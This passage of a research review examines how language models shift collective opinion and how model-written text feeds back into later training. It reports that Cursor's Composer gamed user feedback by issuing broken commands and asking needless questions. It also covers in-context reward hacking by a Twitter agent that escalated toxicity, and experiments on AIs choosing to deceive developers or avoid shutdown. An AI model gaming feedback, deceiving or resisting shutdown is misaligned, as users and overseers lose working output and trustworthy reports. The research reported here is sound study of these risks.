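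Language models also make poor substitutes for people in this kind of study because they conform too readily. Proma and colleagues found that their models usually moved toward other people's ratings more than real participants did. The correlation between how far a rating was from the others' average and how far it then moved was about 0.33 for the participants and averaged 0.47 for the six models that answered without a reasoning stage. Compared with the participants, the models also chose to follow people whose opinions were further from their own. People's preference for like-minded company slows convergence, so a simulation that understates this preference will make a population look more uniform than it would become.

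Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, found that groups of simulated people lost diversity of opinion even when nobody was trying to influence them. In a pilot run, each simulated person chose an opening opinion, but all of them hedged, which left no disagreement to study, so Nasim and Fay had to assign the opinions instead. They also cite DEBATE, a benchmark comparing models with real groups discussing more than a hundred topics, where the models converged too much.

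*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), by He, Shen and colleagues, simulated a forum of 200 Reddit users. When 80 AI advocates were added, 35% of the users were against capitalism at the end, compared with 2% without the advocates. This result is a poor guide to how far advocates could move a real population, because the simulated users drift so far without any. In the run on feminism without advocates, none of the 200 users was against it at the end, which is hard to imagine of 200 real Reddit users.

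### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. They first removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use. Software then extracted 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts are usually farther apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

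Qiu and colleagues expected the diversity of what users wrote to fall over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Heavier users might have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

They also expected the trend to bend downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On the main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study. Results on other measures of diversity were broadly consistent with this for two of the replacements and mixed for the other, the last update of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

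A bend could also appear because different people started using the site after an update. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each user's identity, language, conversation length and stage of use. They ran six versions of this analysis, varying the measure and the data included. Updates were associated with lower diversity in all six, but the result was statistically significant in only two, and the result for their main measure just missed the usual cutoff (p = 0.07). The six versions share much of their data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

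Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the study measured which subjects people brought to ChatGPT, and these can narrow while opinions about them stay just as varied. For example, if an update made the model better at homework, people would bring it more homework. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they don't know what caused the declines. They suggest a better test, in which a browser extension changes chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

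### When an AI edits what people tell one another

People also encounter models inside other services. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to rewrite users' posts, a feature it dropped in 2026. On X, users can press a button to have Grok explain someone else's post. In such cases the AI affects what people appear to think, and so what their friends respond to.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether such editing is neutral. They told nine models to improve posts or turn arguments into posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They used a set of classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and excluded edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would publish those.

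When Google's Gemma 3 12B edited posts to improve them on six of the topics, it made them more favourable on five and less favourable on atheism. The other models mostly did much the same. The five topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of this may reflect a general tendency to make text more positive rather than a political lean. Models' stated opinions on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. When asked about atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions, but they still edited posts to be less favourable to it. Political questionnaires can therefore miss this kind of bias.

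To find out what happens when many people use such an editor, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an initial opinion x(0). In every round, they combine it with the opinions they read from the people they follow:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here s is stubbornness, the weight a person keeps on their initial opinion, and Wᵢⱼ is person j's share of the influence on person i. The function f is the AI's edit. In the simplest case, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, which moves every opinion part of the way toward a fixed point ν. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν.

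If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the average opinion shifts in the long run by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

where the one-off bias is the average change from editing everyone's initial opinion once. Suppose that 0 stands for the habit account of addiction and 1 for the disease account, and that the average opinion is 0.4. An AI that moves every post a tenth of the way toward 0.7 has a one-off bias of 0.03. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the average opinion ends up 0.057 higher, nearly twice that bias. With a stubbornness of 0.1, it ends up 0.142 higher, almost five times the bias. The shift builds up because people read the edited posts, move slightly, and write new posts that the AI edits again.

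Unlike the runaway loop in the lock-in model, this shift has a limit, because everyone keeps some attachment to their initial opinion. If the editing stopped, opinions would return to where they would have settled without the AI. That reversal depends on initial opinions never changing, which is more plausible over a month than over a generation, since a child who grows up reading edited posts may have no earlier opinion to return to.

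Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated how opinions spread on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections, using edits based on Gemma's behaviour. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people weren't stubborn and the two sides were almost evenly matched. But 8.9 was the most extreme result, and the simulation had no human participants and assumed that the 60% let the AI edit everything they wrote. It shows that a network can multiply a small bias, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast for any real platform.

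The last part of the study looked at who controls such a bias. X has published the instructions behind its "Explain this post" button, so the researchers could reproduce the feature. They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed them, most agreed and 4% disagreed. After allowing for repeated measurements, the gap in agreement was about 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

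They traced most of the gap to one of X's four guidelines, which asked for truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The posts were ten years old and covered a single subject, so the test doesn't show how Grok treats politics in general. The researchers also concluded that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act is likely to prevent this sort of influence, because a slanted edit is usually neither illegal nor false.

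### Breaking the loop

The threshold in the lock-in model depends on the product of the two trust weights, so interrupting the loop at either end would prevent lock-in. If a developer could stop an AI from counting its own influence as new evidence, people could keep trusting it as much as before.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do part of this. The models read artificial reports on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a package was authentic. Each report stated whether it contained a new observation or passed on an earlier one. Training penalized a model for changing its answer when a report only repeated old evidence and for failing to respond correctly to new evidence.

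After ordinary training on the same questions, eight successive repetitions of one observation shifted the answer of the first model, Qwen3-4B, by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to move an undecided model from 50% to 73%. With the new method, the average shift was 0.09, enough to move it from 50% to 52%. Models trained with the new method also became better at using new evidence, with errors 41% and 44% smaller, so they were not simply ignoring everything they read. In a simulated conversation where more confident answers came back more often as hearsay, the method reduced the various errors by 65% to 91%.

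The method works only if the labels are correct, and in the experiment the researchers supplied them. Someone who tells a chatbot that addiction is a disease doesn't usually say where the idea came from, and often couldn't. So a developer would first have to solve the harder problem of tracing where opinions originated. Solving it would fix only the model's side of the loop, because users might still not keep careful track of their own evidence.

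A population might also correct itself. In the network model of Ghosh and colleagues, a few well-connected people, called teachers, gradually learn the truth and pull their neighbours' beliefs along, until the false belief stops being stable and the whole population abandons it. Ghosh and colleagues calculate when this tipping point arrives. They also compare groups of teachers for which the share of the network's connections, multiplied by learning speed, is the same. A few fast learners with very many connections tip the population sooner than a larger group of slow ones, provided that the teachers begin more convinced of the falsehood than the population is when it tips.

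Rescue is certain in this model if teachers have any influence at all, because their conviction grows at a constant rate and nothing can weaken it. Real experts waver, lose followers and sometimes use the same chatbot as everyone else. The formula for the tipping point also failed on networks of tight clusters, where most of a person's friends know one another, as in many real communities.

### Amplified biases and borrowed words

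Experiments with people support one part of the loop. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied how repeated exchanges with AI alter people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements. Huang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both cite their work as evidence that such exchanges can amplify biases. Experiments like these are needed because equations and simulated people can't establish that real people carry a bias forward. But as Qiu and colleagues point out, laboratory studies of human-AI feedback use artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. People have more at stake in a belief about addiction, and they can ask a friend or a doctor about it, so the loop may be much weaker for such a belief.

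Researchers have also looked for the influence of models in the words people use. Among the studies that Qiu and colleagues cite, Yakura et al. (2024) reports evidence that language models have influenced spoken communication, and Liang et al. (2024) tracks AI-modified text in peer reviews for AI conferences. Speech is better evidence of a change in people, because a reviewer can paste in a paragraph from ChatGPT without adopting its vocabulary, while someone who uses words typical of a model in unscripted conversation has usually absorbed them.

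Still, a change of vocabulary is weak evidence of a change of belief. A lecturer can start saying "delve" instead of "look into" without changing any of their opinions. They may also have picked up the word from other people rather than from a model, since fashionable words spread even among people who have never used a chatbot.

A loaded word such as "disease" is better evidence of what people believe about addiction, but people can adopt it because their doctor uses it or because it sounds kinder, and still think of addiction as a habit. Others may accept the disease account but keep their old words. To find out whether the belief has spread with the word, researchers would have to ask people about what the belief implies, such as whether a person with an addiction can recover without medical treatment.

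## How model-written text and decisions return to later models

A model can change what later models learn without changing anyone's mind. If a web page calls addiction a disease, a later model trained on that page learns the phrase whether the writer believes it, finds it kinder than the alternatives, or pasted it from a chatbot.

Kulveit and colleagues expected models' outputs to reach later models by three routes. Developers would train on web pages that earlier models had written, tune models on users' conversations, and eventually update a model continuously from its own outputs and users' responses. With each successive route, the delay shrinks, more of the earlier model's weights carry over, and more of the training data comes from the model's own interactions. By late 2026 companies were using all three routes, although the clearest examples of near-continuous updating come from coding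 assistants.

### Model-written pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

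*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure, finding significant signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages from July 2026, though on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Covering only English pages can't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Both teams used the same detection program, but Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also corrected for its mistakes, including the AI text it misses. The correction relies on how the program performs on test documents, which may differ from ordinary web pages, so the true share is less certain than either number suggests.

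Visokay and colleagues found model-written text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia's. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on only about 1% of pages at .edu and .gov addresses. A developer who favours well-known institutions will therefore collect less of it than the overall figure implies, but no developer can avoid the period in which it spread. Anthropic (2026) says its crawlers collected data for Claude Opus 5 between March 2024 and July 2026, though many of the pages they found will be older.

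A small calculation shows how such pages can change the record. Suppose that half of human writers call addiction a disease, a model does so 80% of the time, and the model has written 24% of the pages on the subject. Then 57% of the pages call addiction a disease, although no human writer has changed their mind. If the next model repeats what it learned from this text, and its pages replace the old model's, the figure falls to 52% and then drifts back toward 50%, because human writers still produce 76% of the pages and remain evenly split. But if post-training restores the 80% rate in every generation, the figure stays at 57%. Publishing model text can thus keep the web's content skewed for as long as a developer keeps renewing the model's bias, but it can't increase the skew unless people also change what they write.

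The style of the written record has already changed in this way. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common as in 2023 and words that models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency. Models wrote some of those pages, so the counts can't show how much people's own style has changed.

### Conversations and continuous updates

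Anthropic lists among its training sources conversations that users submit as feedback, conversations it flags for breaking its rules, and conversations from users who have opted into training. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that users had to turn the training setting on until September 2025, when the terms began to allow training on their conversations unless they turned it off. Çıtak (2025), in *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline*, says the change matches OpenAI's consumer policy and excludes business customers. These policies set only what the companies are allowed to use, and the amount they actually use could be far smaller.

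What a later model learns from a conversation depends on how the developer uses that conversation in training. Training on the assistant's words teaches the later model the earlier model's account of addiction, while training on users' reactions teaches it whatever those users approved of, which may differ from that account.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened this loop from months to hours. It trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users and produces a new version every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. An autocomplete model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

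Frequent updates also gave Composer more chances to exploit the feedback. According to a summary on daily.dev, it learned to avoid negative scores by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor could recognise these as faults because users wanted working code. If a general assistant learned as quickly from people's reactions to its explanation of addiction, its developer would have no comparable way to tell whether the explanation had become better or just more agreeable.

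### When models choose between texts

Models also affect the record by choosing among existing texts, for example when they recommend products, screen job applications or select papers. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour items that a model has described. It used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and another by a model. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a plain list of features, so that the models would write from the same facts. Models and a few people then chose between the two versions, and the models were sometimes judging their own text.

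The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the model-written description.

| Items | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For products, the gap between models and people is too large to dismiss, but the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, who could also answer that they had no preference. Some models often picked whichever item came first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which cancels out this habit on average but also hides part of any real preference, so the test may understate these models' bias. All the models date from the GPT-4 era or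 before, and the size of the bias may be different in current ones.

In hiring, a similar preference could affect people's income. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang had several models write alternative versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. On their measure of bias, which controls for quality, the major models favoured their own versions over the human ones by 67–82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or letting several models vote, reduced the bias by 17–63%.

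Studies of real decisions have found less favouritism toward model-written text. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. At one conference, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra favour for model-assisted papers disappeared once Sharma and colleagues allowed for quality, because the assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general and more of the weak papers were model-assisted.

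Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran an experiment at another of these conferences, ICML 2026. They randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help from them. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, so the two groups differed less than intended. People who make the final judgement may also filter out much of a model's preference, whereas a fully automatic screen would apply it to everyone.

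A model that prefers model-written prose could spread a particular belief even if it has no preference for that belief. If it selects well-phrased articles about addiction, it will pick more of the articles that models wrote, along with whatever account of addiction they give. People also have a reason to adopt models' style. A job applicant who thinks the software prefers its own style can have it rewrite their résumé even if they don't like the style, and the next crawl for training data will contain more of it.

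### A loop within one deployment

A model can also respond to the effects of its own output without retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an agent tasked with attracting engagement on Twitter. The agent repeatedly reads its previous posts and the reactions to them, then writes a more provocative version. Engagement rises and the posts become more toxic, although nobody asked for toxicity. Pan and co-authors call this in-context reward hacking because the model uses what has accumulated in its input to pursue a measurable goal in a harmful way. Testing the model with a fixed list of questions would miss the problem because nothing in such a test reacts to the answers.

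If an agent finds that posts calling addiction a disease attract the most replies, it will write more of them. Its weights don't change in the process, so deleting the conversation removes what it learned. But the posts stay online, and a later model may learn from them long after the agent has stopped running.

### Replacing old data and adding to it

In 2024, Shumailov and co-authors reported in *Nature* that models degrade when developers repeatedly train them on earlier models' output, an effect known as model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If one in 100 pages that a model writes describes addiction as a response to loneliness, and a developer trains the next model only on 100 of its pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains that account. In that case, neither the new model nor its successors can learn the account from their training data.

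In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models on model-written logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The models' answers stayed correct but became less varied. Adding fresh data slowed this loss of variety but didn't stop it.

Developers can also keep their original data and add the new text to it, which greatly reduces the buildup of random error. Suppose each generation of model estimates a single average from text, and every batch of text is the same size. If each new batch replaces the old one, the errors add up, and after ten generations the variance of the estimate is 10 times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, and the variance is 1.55 times what it was after the first generation. It never exceeds 1.65 times, however long the process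 continues.

Keeping the old data protects a model much better against random loss than against a bias that every generation shares. Suppose each model writes "disease" 2 percentage points more often than the text it learned from. After nine rounds of retraining, the shift is 18 points if new text replaces the old data and 3.9 points if it is added to the old data. Keeping the old data slows the shift a great deal, but the shift still has no limit short of 100%.

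Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a loop in which a model's output both trains the next version and changes who uses it (*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*). They had models continue news articles, then trained the next version on those continuations. To imitate left-leaning readers giving up on the model, they reduced the share of left-leaning articles in each round. They then had the model continue a balanced set of articles and used a classifier to count how many continuations leaned right.

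For Llama 3.1 8B, that share rose from 56% to 71% in three rounds when each version built on the previous one. It rose only to 60% when human-written articles replaced the model's own text in the same changing mix, so roughly three-quarters of the increase came from training on the model's output. When the researchers instead restarted from the base model in every round, the share rose to 65% with model text and 61% with human text. This supports the idea that carrying over more of the earlier model's weights strengthens the feedback loop. But the researchers chose how quickly readers left, so the experiment can't show how fast any real company's model would drift.

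Adding the old data slowed the rise in bias on this task but didn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues did better by generating four continuations for each article, choosing among them by fluency and similarity to the original, and drawing more examples from the neglected side. This method still depended on human writing because the comparison needed the article's real continuation. In a separate task with math problems, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed in the loop, but only because the model got worse overall.

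Suppose a model answers "disease" 50% of the time, and people shown one answer of each kind choose "disease" 60% of the time. If the developer trains only on the chosen answers, the next model answers "disease" 55% of the time, and the model after ten rounds does so 89% of the time. If half of the training data in every round is human text that says "disease" 50% of the time, the model settles at 55%. These figures assume that readers' tastes stay fixed, though tastes can change along with the model.

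In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation by letting people's preferences shift toward what the model shows them. They prove that, without outside data, an answer with a large enough head start in both the model and people's preferences takes over completely. With a large enough share of fixed reference data in every round, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. That end point depends on the reference data, so a developer who chooses the data also influences what people come to prefer.

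### Text about AI

Models learn from the web what AI systems are like, and they can get it wrong. Kulveit blamed text on the web for other companies' models calling themselves ChatGPT, but training a model directly on ChatGPT's answers could produce the same mistake. We can't tell from the name alone which of these happened. The difference matters because a model trained on another's answers may also inherit its views on many other subjects.

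In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text directly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the material about AI. The added documents, written by other language models, made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Only some of the scenarios matched situations in the added documents.

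| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

In this experiment, learning from descriptions of AI made a model more like the AI described, without any person having to read or believe them. The effect persisted after post-training. When both models had received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

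Bad examples had a weaker and less consistent effect. After post-training, the model trained on them made better choices than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to represent bad behaviour clearly enough for post-training to suppress it. The models were small and answered two-option questions, and leading companies use more extensive post-training, so the percentages don't apply to commercial assistants. But only the text about AI differed between the models, so the experiment is good evidence that such text can change a model's behaviour.

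Other biases from pretraining can persist through post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared models from three families before and after post-training and found that post-training mostly preserved their stereotypes, along with the parts of the network responsible for them. A bias that enters through the web may therefore survive in an assistant unless its developer trains specifically against it.

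### A lineage as one agent

Roman Leventov, who wrote *Predictive Minds* with Kulveit and von Stengel, has suggested that we can treat a developer's successive models as one agent whose memory is the internet. A single model can't remember last year's conversations, but if its training data include news and discussions about its predecessors, it could recognise their history as its own and form beliefs about the future of the series. A model that expects its successors to transform the economy by 2030 will tell users so, some users will repeat it, and the prediction will end up in the next model's training data. The series may learn only once a year, but Leventov pointed out that societies and governments often learn no faster.

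This is more than a figure of speech only if there is some continuity between generations. A later model has to identify with an earlier one, as Kulveit and colleagues noted, and correctly recognize which effects the earlier model had. A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT when a company other than OpenAI made it has failed to do this.

Much of the continuity between models comes from the weights when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, but mostly from the data, the written rules for the assistant's behaviour, and the staff who apply them when it trains a new one from scratch. In the second case, it may be more accurate to call the company, rather than the model, the agent. Leventov had earlier treated developers and their models as a single agent.

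A worldview can persist without any of this, just as a student can learn from an unsigned article that addiction is a disease.

### What can break the loop

Developers can remove model-written text before training, but the result depends on how much of it their detector catches. Suppose that models wrote 24% of a crawl, and a filter wrongly removes 2% of the human pages. If the filter catches 90% of the model pages, they make up 3% of what remains. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of AI text on a benchmark in several languages. At that rate, model pages would still make up about 21.5% of the filtered crawl. Detectors also can't identify ideas that came from a model. If someone learns the disease account from a chatbot and describes it in their own words, even a perfect filter would keep the page, because a human wrote it.

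Developers can avoid part of this problem by keeping text from before ChatGPT, which no chatbot could have influenced. But old text doesn't cover new clinical trials. If those trials favour the habit account, a developer who relies mostly on old text will keep that evidence from the model. New writing by people with independent knowledge, such as researchers who report their own results, is more useful because it lets the model adapt.

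Tasks with checkable answers give a model feedback that doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A program either passes its tests or fails, and a proof checker rejects a bad proof however many endorsements it has online. This feedback can keep a model right about code and mathematics, but as the logic experiment showed, answers can stay correct while their variety shrinks. Checks also don't help with questions that no test can settle, such as whether "disease" is the right word for addiction.

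Competition among developers limits this shift to the extent that their models differ. Suppose four developers' models each write 6% of the pages about addiction, and human writers call it a disease 50% of the time. If the models do so 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, their combined text also averages 50%, and the record doesn't change. If all four do so 80% of the time, the record shifts to 57%, the same as if one developer's model had written all of the model-written pages. Amayuelas and colleagues found a tilt across 11 models, which suggests that real developers are closer to the second case on contested topics.

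## Whether a shared shift would improve beliefs or entrench errors

If most chatbots lean the same way on a contested question, a whole population may shift in that direction. The shift could still be good for people such as a parent who believes that vaccines cause autism, since almost any leading model would give a more accurate answer. But it could mislead a scientist who has correctly spotted a mistake in the textbooks, if the models repeat that mistake.

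### The case for convergence

In *Pro-social media* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews writes that some communication technologies make people's pictures of reality diverge, while others make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by letting Protestants spread their ideas and readers compare contradictory texts. Social media does the same by showing everyone a different feed. American television news had the opposite effect. There were only three networks, and in the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of their newscasts.

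Matthews thinks chatbots resemble television in that they behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over and whether the shooting was justified. Grok answered no to both questions, which annoyed many conservatives, and Matthews says other leading models answer similarly. Matthews is less sure about sycophancy, which could give each user a different picture of reality, but suspects it supports outright delusions only in a minority of users, after long conversations.

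In *How AI will reshape public opinion* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots will spread expert opinion. As the news site Hvylya summarises the essay, social media rewards posts that alarm and divide people, whereas companies build chatbots to be accurate and useful. Chatbots also answer politely and, unlike newspapers, can respond to each user's own reasons for doubt. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on personal experience of using the models. Kotran adds that developers have a commercial reason to make their models accurate, because they build them mainly for businesses, and lawyers and bankers need correct facts. That incentive is strongest for claims a lawyer would check, and much weaker for choices such as whether to call addiction a disease or a habit.

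John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the idea in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Language models simulated users, half of them with opinions taken from survey data, who discussed politics with each of the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right, and concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions.

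The formula produces much of this conclusion by itself. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the answer 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. A user who starts at 10 ends at 8.8 and a user who starts at 0 ends at 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. The gap would shrink by the same amount whatever the answer, as long as everyone got the same one. If the chatbot instead moved its answer halfway toward each user's opinion, the gap would shrink only to 9. So the analysis measures the chatbots' answers but assumes how far people will move toward them. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure comes from trials in which researchers had told the models to persuade people, and that those trials don't support such a figure even for persuasion.

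### Fact-checks on X

Better evidence comes from people who ask chatbots to settle arguments. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with Grok 54.5% of the time, with Perplexity 57.7% of the time and with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites later figures from the same project, which counted 1,555,275 requests. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By that measure, Grok was about as good as another human fact-checker, though the low agreement among the humans shows that many of these posts were hard to judge.

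Renault and colleagues also studied 1,592 Americans and showed some of them chatbots' fact-checks. The fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This supports Williams's argument that chatbots can spread better information.

Matthews's argument about a shared reality has weaker support. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both had checked, and opposite ratings to 13.6%. The people who asked Grok were mostly Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were mostly Democrats. Participants in the experiment also reacted along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In the 1960s, by contrast, Americans of both parties watched the same three newscasts.

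People can be misinformed by doubting something true as well as by believing something false. Wack and Warren found that the chatbot Grok often confirms accurate posts, a benefit that other systems hardly provide. X's volunteer fact-checkers can attach a visible note to a misleading post, but the site's rules prevent them from displaying one that confirms an accurate post. In a sample of requests from early 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. If most of those verdicts were right, Grok was confirming accurate posts about as often as it was debunking false ones.

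Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers mostly had to take its word. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, although the test used only ten claims, all already spreading online.

### A comparison with deliberation

We can judge whether a fact-check improved someone's beliefs by whether it was correct, but people disagree about the correct answer on a policy such as a tax reform. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) therefore judge a model's influence against deliberative polling, a process they consider fair. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions on some proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree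 with one another, before giving their opinions again. The change in their opinions indicates what the public might think if it had time to study the subject.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and others were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, so the study comes closer than most persuasion trials to measuring the influence models have by default.

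Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The association was statistically significant for the questions about politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but absent among people who talked about travel. The models also had very similar effects on opinion, which fits other evidence that rival models lean the same way.

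This is encouraging, but it assumes that deliberative polls move opinion in a good direction. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can write the briefing materials from a completely neutral position. They also note that the deliberative ideal comes from Western liberal democracies and that polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. A model with newer information could do better than the poll and get a lower score for it. More seriously, a model and a briefing book could repeat the same mistaken expert opinion, and the benchmark would count their agreement as a success.

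*AI and Democratic Publics* questions the standard, arguing that scholars pay too much attention to deliberation among randomly chosen citizens and too little to the lasting groups through which people act together. A union or a patients' association can put pressure on a government for years, whereas the participants in a deliberative poll disband when it ends. A model could therefore shift each person's opinion just as a deliberative poll would and still weaken a democracy, if people consulted it instead of joining such groups.

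DeliberationBench also gives a reason to doubt that models bring people together, even though they moved the average opinion on its proposals in an apparently sensible direction. The spread of opinions (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points on an 11-point scale in the deliberative polls but rose by about 0.10 points after conversations with models, though the researchers couldn't rule out a similar rise in the control group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation but didn't test it.

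### When the shared answer is wrong

Suppose that on 100 disputed questions the average person is right about 60 and the expert consensus is right about 90. If everyone adopts the consensus, the average person will be right about 30 more questions, but nobody will be right about the other ten, although some people were before. Williams acknowledges that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and warns that losing variety of opinion could be dangerous.

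Television news had the same weakness. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, as Matthews recounts, Smith could say the same things on the air, because the mood of the country and of the news organisations had changed. Much of the pressure for that change came from outside the networks, from a civil rights movement whose members did not take their opinions from the evening news.

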